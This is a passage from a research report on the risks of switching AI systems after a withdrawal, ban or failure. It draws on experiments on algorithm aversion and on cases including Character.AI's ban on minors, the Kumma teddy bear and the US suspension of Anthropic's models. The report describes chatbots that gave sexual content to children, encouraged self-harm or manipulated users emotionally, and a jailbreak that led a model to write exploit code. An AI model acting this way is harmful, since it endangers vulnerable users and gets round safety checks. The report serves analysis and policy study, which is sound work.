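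Loose regulation of the alternative probably makes things worse, but the evidence for this is thinner. Heroin users have no reliable way to know what they are buying. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that r/The_Donald became more toxic because Reddit's moderators no longer had power over it. However, r/Incels lost the same moderators without a significant rise in toxicity, and German coal plants did more harm than the nuclear plants they replaced, even though they were legal and regulated.

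### How far this applies to AI

The OxyContin case is most like a developer tightening the safeguards on a popular model. The product remains available but can no longer be used for one dangerous purpose, and people who want it for that purpose may switch to an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. If Evans and colleagues' result also holds for AI, switching will be most common among people who already know how to get and run such a model. The effect is likely to be smaller, though, because people dependent on opioids face withdrawal symptoms, whereas many people whose chatbot refuses a request will give up.

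Germany was like a deployer that has to keep a service running. When a reactor closes, the grid draws on whatever plants have spare capacity. Similarly, a company that switches off its support chatbot while customers are still writing in will be tempted to use whichever rival it can connect first. But Jarvis and colleagues only had to compare costs and pollution, because electricity is the same whether it comes from uranium or coal. A company replacing a chatbot would also have to compare answers, since two chatbots can answer the same question differently.

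The Reddit studies involve people leaving one digital service for another that may be free and easy to reach. However, people visit a forum because others are there, and a new forum starts with fewer users. A chatbot is useful without other users, so people who switch chatbots give up less, and their use may fall less than posting did. Users leaving companion apps, who may be attached to one particular chatbot, provide a more direct test.

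The state-by-state method could work for AI too. If a developer suddenly withdrew a widely used chatbot, researchers could compare places where many people had relied on it with places where few had. They would need usage figures from before the withdrawal, which the developer might not share. They would also need a harm that is already recorded the same way everywhere. Death certificates list the drugs involved in an overdose, but no comparable record names the chatbot that gave bad advice. The study would therefore have to look for changes in something hospitals already count, such as accidental poisonings, and it could detect only a fairly large effect.

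## Experiments on how people react after an AI system errs

Someone who has watched an AI system fail has good reason to abandon it if the evidence suggests that the alternative will do better. Experiments can test whether people had such a reason, because the researchers control which errors people see and know which option is better. Hospital records could show whether people came to harm after leaving a chatbot, but not whether they had good reason to leave.

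### Choosing the worse forecaster

The best-known experiments are in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first, 361 people at a university laboratory played business school admissions officers and used details such as test scores and work experience to predict how well real students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. One group made 15 practice predictions and saw how far off they were, another saw the model's predictions and errors, a third saw both, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each prediction that came close.

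People who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen their own predictions do worse. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly put people off their own predictions, although these were less accurate. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had no practice and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's predictions.

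The effect also appeared when people chose between the model and another participant, and when they predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, a task on which human errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the airline study with 1,036 people because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results, and they found the effect again.

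It was reasonable for people who had expected the model to be nearly perfect to lose some confidence in it, but choosing the human instead was a mistake. Across the five studies, people who saw both sets of practice predictions were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them had seen it do better than the human. Unequal scrutiny can't explain that choice, because they had seen the same number of predictions from each.

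The experiments offered only an all-or-nothing choice between the model and a person. A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A clinic might therefore keep its staff using a helpful chatbot by letting nurses correct its answers, though the clinic would still have to check that the corrections improved the answers.

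### Later experiments with language models

The 2015 experiments used a statistical formula that gave a number without an explanation. People may react differently to a chatbot that argues for its answers. Recent results give little support to the idea that people generally overreact to AI errors.

Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people to evaluate answers to economics questions and varied what they knew about whether a person or an algorithm had written each one. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers. This is evidence against a general dislike of algorithms, but it doesn't contradict the earlier finding, which concerned people who had just watched an algorithm make mistakes. In the 2015 experiments, people who had not seen the model's predictions had more confidence in the model than in the human.

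Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) present a more direct challenge in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In the first of their four experiments, 123 psychology students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, the OpenAI language model GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, which covered a question the student had felt unsure about, the adviser always disagreed with the student.

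The students learned from the adviser's errors, but many still followed it after it had been wrong four times in a row. They adopted its final answer 95% of the time if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. Jones and colleagues calculated that about 40% would have changed their answer by chance.

In the second experiment, 128 students had the same conversations without learning the correct answers, and the adviser's record did not significantly affect whether they followed its advice. In the fourth experiment, which did give feedback, participants followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. This difference may reflect how well language models argue more than what people think of machines. The instructions in the first experiment, for example, did not identify the adviser as an AI system.

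The importance of feedback helps explain why a public incident can have such a large effect. A patient who gets the wrong painkiller dose from a chatbot may never find out. If a newspaper reports the error, thousands of users get feedback at once about the incumbent but none about its rival.

Students in the first experiment also estimated fairly accurately how often their adviser had been wrong, but they did not judge the cause well. They thought a consistently wrong adviser was about as likely to have made honest errors as to have been instructed to mislead them. Someone choosing a replacement needs to know the cause, because a rival system might share a gap in knowledge but not a bad instruction.

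Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. They measured reactions by how much money participants then bid to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The last column of the table multiplies that reward by the success rate participants had seen.

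| Failures in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of one use at that success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

Bids fell by 6 cents as the value fell by 20. By this rough measure, people were too wary of the best tool and reacted too little to the differences between tools. However, they had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some may have bid low because they doubted their ability.

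Anthis and colleagues had also expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones, but found no significant difference in bids (23 cents against 25). However, according to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), people read too much into an AI system's failures on tasks that humans find easy. A mistake on an easy task could therefore drive people away from a system that is good overall, though the bids suggest that a lower opinion does not always change what people will pay.

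People's reactions also vary widely. In the survey behind *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that experience of false answers from language models had not changed their trust, while 31% described a significant loss. Some of that 31% had not known about the problem and probably lost trust when they saw an example in the survey.

### Whether blame spreads to other AI systems

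How people react after an AI system errs depends partly on whether they blame that system or all of them. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments on this with 3,724 participants. In one, 205 people read about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, which was true, and half read that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm (or, for the second group, a person) was to make the same kind of error in Kentucky. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. A similar gap appeared among 202 people who worked or had trained in technology.

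That comparison alone doesn't show that blame spread, because participants might have expected more errors from algorithms before they read the story. A later experiment with 403 people makes this explanation less likely. When researchers told some of them that states use different contractors and that their algorithms have little in common, the gap between algorithms and people fell from 0.89 points to 0.19. Longoni and colleagues conclude that people generalise from one algorithm to another because they think algorithms are much the same.

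People who read about an algorithm's failure were also less willing to apply for benefits calculated by an algorithm than people who read about a human failure were to apply for benefits calculated by a person. In another experiment, the gap disappeared when a person would make the final decision with an algorithm's help.

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, looked at deliberate wrongdoing. Their participants read about an assistant that installed malicious software on a work computer as an excuse for falling behind, or about one that followed the rules. They then rated how likely the assistant, and others like it, were to act immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7. In the first study, of about 720 people, the bad assistant lowered opinions of its whole group whether it was a chatbot or a human. In the second, with 684 people, the groups were wider:

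| Rating of likely immorality | After normal behaviour | After wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
| AIs in general, after reading about an AI assistant | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general, after reading about a human assistant | 4.05 | 4.15 |

The AI's behaviour damaged the reputation of all AIs, but the human's behaviour did not significantly affect the reputation of all humans. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. But comparing AIs with humans is not a fair test of how people judge rival providers, because everyone has met many humans and few would change their view of humanity after one story. Even after the wrongdoing, participants rated AIs as less likely than humans to act immorally. The study also measured opinions, not choices between an AI assistant and a human one.

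*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which people worked with several algorithms. When one performed poorly, they became less willing to use unrelated ones.

If users blame other AI systems for one system's failure, switching to another AI system becomes less appealing, and turning to a person or going without becomes more appealing. Suppose a patient expects good advice 90% of the time from the clinic's chatbot, 85% from a rival chatbot and 80% from a nurse. If the patient lowers the first figure to 70% after a failure, the rival becomes the best choice. But if the patient also lowers the rival's figure to 75%, the nurse becomes the best choice.

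Distrusting other AI systems after one fails can protect people from rushing to a system that nobody has tested. It can also do harm if no nurse is available and a patient goes without advice, or if someone who needs disability benefits decides not to apply. Whether the distrust is justified depends on how similar the systems are. Two chatbots that run on the same model may well fail in the same way, but the benefits algorithms of two different states probably have less in common.

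People do not always lose trust in an AI system when someone using it fails. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 people judged a technician who worked with AI support. When the technician failed, their trust in the technician fell, but trust in the AI did not change detectably. A deployer whose customers react this way might replace or retrain its staff and keep a faulty system.

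People seem less likely to blame other brands for one brand's failure than to blame other algorithms for one algorithm's failure. When Longoni and colleagues attributed the same failure to an algorithm, a person or a brand, expectations of another failure averaged 5.14 for a second algorithm, 4.46 for a second person and 4.21 for a second brand. Users who think of chatbots as competing brands may therefore be more willing to try a rival than users who think of them all as AI. The researchers leave open how far their results apply to customer service chatbots.

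### When a more accurate replacement does worse

Even a switch made for good reasons can go wrong at first, because people have learned when to trust the old system. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with an online game. Paid workers decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with help from an AI system that was right 80% of the time. Accepting its advice earned 4 cents if the advice was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead get the correct answer another way, but they earned nothing for that object. The system made its mistakes on a particular kind of object, such as blue squares, so workers could earn more by learning which advice to reject.

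After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers replaced the system with one that was right 85% of the time. If the new system made errors only where the old one had, teams did better. If it made errors on objects that workers had learned to trust the old one with, teams did worse than those that had kept the old, less accurate system.

Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old system got right that the new one also gets right:

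*C* = (cases both systems get right) / (cases the old system gets right).

A score of 1 means the new system makes no new errors. The example below uses the game's payments. It assumes that a worker has learned exactly when to trust the old system and keeps the same habits for the next 100 objects.

| System | Accuracy | Compatibility | Worker's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 80% | | $3.20 |
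| New, no new errors | 85% | 1 | $3.20 |
| New, errors spread evenly over all objects | 85% | 0.85 | $0.80 |
| New, errors only on objects the worker trusts it with | 85% | 0.81 | $0.20 |

In the last row, the worker accepts advice on 80 objects, and the advice is right for 65 and wrong for 15. That earns $2.60 and loses $2.40. The result depends on the heavy penalty for mistakes, which Bansal and colleagues chose to imitate high-stakes decisions.

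In the clinic, nurses might have learned to double-check all of the old chatbot's answers about painkillers and to trust it on emergencies. If the rival makes its mistakes on chest pain, the nurses will be checking the wrong answers. This is part of the harm of switching, which is *K* in the formula for net risk. The workers in the game relearned quickly because they saw the result of every decision. The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that people without such feedback may keep their old habits for much longer.

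Compatibility is often low when developers don't plan for it. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, giving the second model in each pair 25 times as much data. The second always performed better, but compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Penalizing new errors during training raised compatibility, at first with little loss of accuracy. A deployer that buys a finished product from another vendor can't retrain it this way, but it can calculate compatibility if it has kept the old system's answers.

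Newer work finds that updated language models can also fail where the old version succeeded. *MUSCLE* (2024) tested updates to open-weight models and found significant regression of this kind across various tasks. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2023) found that one OpenAI update reduced performance by an average of 16.8% on one set of online comments and raised it by 11.8% on another. These studies tested the models without users, so they don't measure how much worse people using the models would do.

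Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, studied people using facial recognition software to identify old photographs. In an online experiment, participants searched for matches to eight photographs without knowing which of two models the software was using each time. In a two-week diary study, ten regular users of a website for identifying American Civil War portraits could switch between the models themselves. Mohanty and colleagues report that a change of model affected what people did and how well they did it, but that people had difficulty noticing the change and formed conflicting theories about how the models differed. A user who doesn't know that the model has changed has no reason to relearn when to trust it.

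### What laboratory choices leave out

None of these experiments let people switch chatbot providers after a failure. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026) cites research in which refusals and poor handling of errors led users to abandon conversations, but someone who abandons a conversation may later return to the same chatbot.

The stakes were also small. In the first experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, relying on a person instead of the model cost participants an average of 40 cents. Patients and clinics have more to lose, which might make them compare the options more carefully or make a frightening failure harder to ignore. Participants could also change their minds freely, whereas a clinic may have signed a contract for several years, connected the chatbot to its patient records and trained its staff to use it. These commitments can keep the clinic using a bad system, but they also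 give it time to test a replacement.

Vendors took no part in the experiments. After a public failure, a rival's sales staff have an incentive to tell customers that their product is different. Longoni and colleagues found that a single sentence telling people that algorithms had little in common stopped most of the blame from spreading to other algorithms. A sales pitch could have the same effect, whether or not the rival's product is safer.

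## Observed switches by users: companion chatbots and blocked services

On 29 October 2025, the chatbot company Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Those users had to find another chatbot, give up these conversations or get around the rule. People faced similar choices when the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, when OpenAI retired its model GPT-4o and when Italy blocked ChatGPT.

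### The lawsuits and the ban

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional people, celebrities or characters users invent. Its users have created more than 10 million of these characters, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of how young people use the service. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide after forming sexual relationships with its chatbots. The company introduced measures against sexual conversations with minors the same day, as eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports.

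Two Texas families later alleged that a chatbot had encouraged one child to self-harm and suggested that killing his parents could be a reasonable response to limits on screen time. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, adds that the US Federal Trade Commission was asking seven companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, how their chatbots affected children.

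Character.AI phased in the ban, first limiting under-18s to two hours of chat a day, then lowering the limit before ending their open-ended chat around 25 November. Jones reports in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* that some heavy users got a few more weeks of hour-long chats. The company planned to identify minors using age-estimation software and an outside firm that checks identity documents.

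The company replaced chat with Stories, in which users choose how a plot develops, and tools for making videos with the characters. BBC's *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots* quotes the chief executive, Karandeep Anand, calling these features "far safer" than an open-ended bot. But they covered only some of what teenagers had used the service for, because Stories gave them no way to confide in a character.

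### Bankruptcy and sale

The company's legal problems continued after the ban. In January 2026, Kentucky became the first US state to sue over harm from a chatbot, and in May, Pennsylvania sued the company over characters that claimed to be licensed medical professionals. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The company blamed its legal costs in part, but Koebler reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) that it also described the business as unsustainable even without those costs.

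Anand put the number of monthly users at about 20 million in October 2025. A court filing a year later put it at 12 million (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). The ban may explain some of that fall, but adults also had reasons to leave. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* describes complaints about advertisements, usage limits, stricter filters and an unpopular new model.

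The sale could amount to another switch, this time under the same name. On 2 December 2026, Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs had won its app, brand and AI models with a bid of over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). The buyer was less than three weeks old, and Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that Character.AI had asked the court to keep the name of its financial backer secret.

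Forty-two attorneys general opposed the original terms of the sale, which covered private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Character.AI now says that no under-18 accounts or data will go to the buyer. Many children's data may still be included, because the states say that the company's records may list them as adults (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*).

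The buyer says it will maintain Character.AI's safety and privacy standards, but the contract it signed in November, when the price was $10 million, did not require it to do so after the sale (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). A court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. If the court approves it, users who stay will be relying on an operator with no safety record to examine.

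### Where the banned users went

Some former users moved to services with fewer protections. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (June 2026) reviewed dozens of companion and role-play platforms and interviewed four developers. After the ban, teenagers filled Reddit threads with requests for alternatives, and small developers went there to recruit them. Dennis Colley, who launched HereHaven in January 2026, said he was "totally trying to capitalise" on people leaving Character.AI. He described his core users as roughly 16 to 25 years old.

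Many of the platforms required only a ticked box as proof of age. Some offered characters built around self-harm, incest or coercion. Noé Campo, who built the platform Seewa AI in three weeks, could read every conversation on it, although the site told users their chats were encrypted and private.

Minh Luong's OpenCharacter let users connect AI models they chose, including open-weight ones with their safeguards removed. Luong read many of the chat logs and found them "quite disturbing". He said most were romantic or sexual role-play and that the users tended to be young, but the platform collected no data on age. He has since sold the platform to a buyer he did not name.

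| Platform | Users, according to its developer | What the developer said about recruitment or age |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCharacter | 100,000 | Gained its first 10,000 through Reddit comments and paid TikTok influencers |
| Seewa AI | Nearly 400 | Promotes the site on Reddit and Discord |
| HereHaven | Not given | Recruits people leaving Character.AI |
| AICHIKI | Not given | Raised the minimum declared age from 13 to 16 |

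This is good evidence that some of Character.AI's users moved to riskier apps. The developers had little reason to lie about having poor practices, and Campo showed a reporter how he could see what users were doing. Their user numbers are weaker evidence, because a developer may exaggerate growth and count people who signed up once and never returned. The Bureau also does not say how many of OpenCharacter's users were minors or how many joined after the ban.

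Even if all 100,000 were banned minors, they would equal only about 5% of the 2.1 million US accounts registered to minors. More minors could have moved, because there are dozens of small platforms and some large ones. *Market overviews*, from the data vendor Synaptic, lists JanitorAI at 97 million and PolyBuzz at 49 million, apparently in monthly web visits, compared with 195 million for Character.AI. A single snapshot cannot show whether JanitorAI or PolyBuzz grew because of the ban.

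### The missing figure

No published survey, traffic data or study appears to show what shares of the banned minors stopped using companion chatbots, moved to another app, or stayed on Character.AI by giving a false age. Without these figures, nobody can say whether the ban raised or lowered total risk.

Web traffic is only weak evidence of whether minors left Character.AI. Similarweb, a traffic-tracking company, estimated that the website had 185.5 million visits in October 2025, 191.2 million in December and 194.4 million in January, according to the statistics site DemandSage. If minors had made 10% of the October visits and all of them had then left, with nothing else changing, December's total would have been about 167 million. Either many minors kept visiting, to use Stories or to chat under a false age, or other visitors made up the difference.

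Similarweb does not report visits by under-18s separately, and these figures leave out the mobile app. Anand said that fewer than 10% of users reported being under 18, but that figure leaves out children who lied about their age. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* notes that it was easy to sign up with a false age.

Interviews and online posts show that several outcomes occurred, but not how common each one was. One user quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, stopped using a platform that asked for a face check because they worried about hacking and identification. Leaving the platform does not show whether the user moved to another app.

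Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 1,458 American teenagers about social media and AI chatbots between 25 September and 9 October 2025, just before the announcement. Researchers could get better evidence by returning to a group like this and asking former Character.AI users what they use now and for how long. They would need to ask about small apps by name and include people who had stopped using chatbots. The Reddit researchers followed some members to new forums by username, but nobody has published a similar match across chatbot apps.

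### How much worse the alternative would have to be

Without the missing figure, we can still work out what would have to be true for the ban to raise total harm. Count the average harm to a banned user on Character.AI as 1. If a share *s* of banned users moves to an app that is *k* times as harmful and the rest stop, the average harm after the ban is *s* × *k*. It rises only if

*s* × *k* > 1.

| Share who move, *s* | Harm rises only if the new app is more than |
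|---|---|
| 5% | 20 times as harmful |
| 10% | 10 times as harmful |
| 25% | 4 times as harmful |
| 50% | Twice as harmful |
| 100% | As harmful as the old one |

If most users stop rather than switch, the ban is therefore not necessarily a regrettable substitution overall, even if a new app is much worse than Character.AI. The new app can still seriously harm the users who switch to it.

Two further groups change the result. Let *a* be the share who keep chatting on Character.AI under a false age, and assume that their harm stays at 1. Let *w* be the average harm to people who stop, for example because they lose a source of comfort. Harm then rises if

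*a* + *sk* + (1 − *a* − *s*)*w* > 1.

If 10% of users move to a new app, 40% stay on Character.AI under a false age and the rest stop without harm, total harm rises only if the new app is more than 6 times as harmful as Character.AI. The threshold would be 10 times if nobody stayed. If 40% stay and stopping causes a fifth as much harm as Character.AI did, it falls to 5 times.

The simple version also assumes that the people who move were at average risk before. Heavy users may be the most at risk and the most determined to find a replacement. If the 10% who move had suffered 40% of the harm on Character.AI, *s* should be 0.4, and the new app only has to be more than 2.5 times as harmful to them for total harm to rise. A survey that only counted how many people switched would miss this, so researchers should also ask how much people had used the old service and how it had affected them.

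Nobody has measured *k* either. The existence of models without safeguards and characters built around self-harm suggests that it is above 1 for some apps. But Character.AI also had serious faults. In 2025 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a character there based on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which kept flirting with a reporter who had said she was a child. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, rates Character.AI and other popular companion platforms "Unacceptable" for under-18s, according to a presentation by Robb. Because these platforms all receive the lowest rating, we can't use the ratings to determine how much worse one is than another.

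Time spent also matters. Luong said the average OpenCharacter user spent about 30 minutes a day there, while Character.AI users averaged two hours, according to the court filing. If both figures are right, each minute on OpenCharacter would have to be four times as harmful as one on Character.AI for *k* to reach 1. This comparison is rough because companies measure use differently. Similarweb's estimates for Character.AI's website, 26 visits a month of 18 minutes each, come to only about 16 minutes a day.

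### Arguments for and against the ban

Supporters of the ban can point to the severity of the alleged harms, which include several deaths, and to the failure of the content filters and parental controls the company had already tried. Nomisha Kurian, a researcher quoted by the BBC, called the ban sensible because it separates creative play from more emotionally sensitive conversations.

Some teenagers agreed. Harrison Dupré, in *Character.AI Users in Full Meltdown After Minors Banned From Chats*, quotes a self-described minor who had spent 13 hours a day on the service. Another, who had tried and failed to quit, wrote that having it taken away was "for the better". These Reddit posts are not a representative sample, and nobody can verify the users' ages. But they describe a real benefit of a ban, which can help people who want to stop but cannot manage it alone.

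A ban may also reduce demand. If companion apps create part of the wish to keep chatting, some users will lose that wish once they are away from the apps. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School analysed 1,200 user goodbyes on the six most-downloaded companion apps, including Character.AI, and found that the apps answered 37.4% of them with emotional manipulation, such as an appeal to guilt. In a follow-up study, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

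The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026), an article by researchers who studied young users, argues that the ban also ended creative and playful uses. Some users in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* wanted restrictions aimed at particular risks, so that they could keep the emotional and creative support. Such restrictions depend on filters that work, and the same study quotes a user whose chatbot kept using sexual language after learning that the user was underage.

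Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, welcomed the ban as a "good first step" but said the company had not addressed the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young people who depended on its chatbots. The gradual reduction in chat time partly addressed this. Jain also pointed out that adults can become dependent and that the ban left the design unchanged for them. Garcia called the company's plan for age checks "meaningless" unless it explained how they would work. These are good reasons to add protections, but they don't show that minors would have been safer if they had kept access.

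A more serious objection to the ban is that teenagers might move to something worse. Matt Navarra, a social media expert, warned of this when Character.AI announced the ban, and the Bureau's report later showed that some had. The evidence so far does not show that this happened often enough, or did enough harm, to outweigh the benefit to those who stopped.

Regulators could reduce the danger by applying the same rules to every companion app, as some chemical regulators do when they restrict a whole class of substances. Baroness Kidron, a member of the UK House of Lords, wants chatbots to meet safety rules before they reach users. Enforcement would still be difficult. Cristina López G, who co-wrote a report on harmful chatbots, told the Bureau that some users teach one another to build chatbots without safeguards.

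### Replika and GPT-4o

Replika's users kept the app but lost erotic role-play, which its developer, Luka, removed in February 2023, shortly after Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. Many users went into crisis when companions they had known for months or years rejected them, according to 404 Media's *‘No Bot is Themselves Anymore’*.

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) found in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* that users saw the update as a break in their companion's identity. The stronger that impression, the more they mourned the old companion and the less they valued the new one. This is evidence for a positive *w*, since losing a chatbot can itself hurt people. But the study measured grief and did not follow users to other apps. Luka restored the feature in March for people who had joined before February, which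 gave many of them a reason to stay.

404 Media also reports that people frustrated by filters on Replika, Character.AI and ChatGPT make their own chatbots on sites such as Chub.ai. Those sites required more technical skill, which probably limited how many people switched. OpenCharacter and similar apps have since made switching easier.

OpenAI offered a closer replacement. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back for paying subscribers within days after users protested. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing it on a given day. Most people had therefore moved to a newer model in the same product. The figure understates how many wanted to keep GPT-4o, because people without a subscription could not select it.

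In *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to save GPT-4o. Some posters relied on the model for work, and others saw it as a companion. Lai concluded that taking away users' choice helped turn individual complaints into a collective protest. Campaigners' posts cannot show what other users did or how many people left for a rival. Still, a company that offers a similar replacement probably loses fewer users to unknown apps than one that offers Stories instead of chat.

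### Italy's block on ChatGPT

In late March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. Because the block was sudden, researchers could compare Italians with people elsewhere in Europe.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Output in Italy fell by around 50% relative to other European countries in the first two business days after the country's ChatGPT block, then recovered. The use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions rose significantly, according to daily data on Google searches and on Tor, software that hides a user's location.

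The researchers conclude that people adapted quickly but lost work while doing so. That lost work counts as changeover harm. But in a later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), they used daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and found that less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code during the block, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. The early 50% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much a block would harm a typical user.

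The search and Tor data also cannot show how many Italians got back into ChatGPT, how many tried a rival, and how many went without. Those who got back in used the same model as before, so the block changed little for them beyond the trouble of evading it. A teenager who gives Character.AI a false age also keeps the same chatbots, but may lose the filters the company built for minors.

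## Observed switches by deployers: a toy, a suspended model and a military contract

When a deployer switches AI systems, the people who depend on its product, such as a child with an AI teddy bear or an intelligence analyst using a military database, seldom have a say. In 2025 and 2026, a toy company, the customers of a suspended model and the US military each had to replace an AI system at short notice. For each case, we ask what somebody had flagged, what replaced the system, how long anyone examined the replacement, and how it turned out.

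### Kumma, the talking teddy bear

Kumma is a $99 teddy bear with a built-in chatbot, sold by the Singapore company FoloToy. In a report on AI toys published on 13 November 2025, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, called Kumma "particularly sexually explicit". When the group's researchers raised the subject of sexual fetishes, the bear went into detail and asked about the user's preferences. It also told them where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, according to *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*, an AFP story published by eNCA.

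Customers could choose which AI model powered the bear. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, attributes the sexual conversations to tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o, the default, and the advice about knives, pills and matches to tests with a model from the French company Mistral. Replacing GPT-4o alone would therefore not have fixed the toy. Since models from two companies had failed in it, part of the fault probably lay in what FoloToy had built around them, such as its instructions and filters.

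OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models for breaking its policies, which forbid using the models to endanger or sexualise minors. FoloToy stopped selling all its products and promised a safety audit of the whole range. Later that month it put the products back on sale after what it called a "full week of rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement".

Reports differ on what replaced GPT-4o. AFP found that FoloToy's website named a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Landymore found two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in the web portal where customers pick a model, which suggests that OpenAI had ended the suspension. Neither company answered Landymore's questions, and it was unclear which model the bear used by default. Both reports could be right, since the bear offered a choice of models. A parent who wanted to know whether Kumma was now safe would have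 had to ask about each one.

A week may be long enough for a test, because software can ask a chatbot thousands of questions in that time. But PIRG's researchers got some of the most graphic answers in conversations that lasted up to an hour, and a test of single questions would miss such failures. FoloToy said it had strengthened its content moderation and added safety rules. Landymore quotes no test results from the company, and neither article reports a test of the relaunched bear.

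It is reasonable to expect some improvement, since OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as safer than GPT-4o and better filters would help with any model. Still, FoloToy had little excuse for hurrying. A clinic that turns off its chatbot leaves patients waiting for answers, but children can still play with a teddy bear that can't talk. When stopping does almost no harm, even a small chance of a bad replacement is a good reason to wait, though waiting would have cost FoloToy sales in the weeks before Christmas.

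### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted organisations that used it to find security flaws in software.

In a letter three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

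The letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, gave a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. The government issued the order after learning of their report.

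Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, other models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had said on the day of the order that other public models could find these flaws without a jailbreak.

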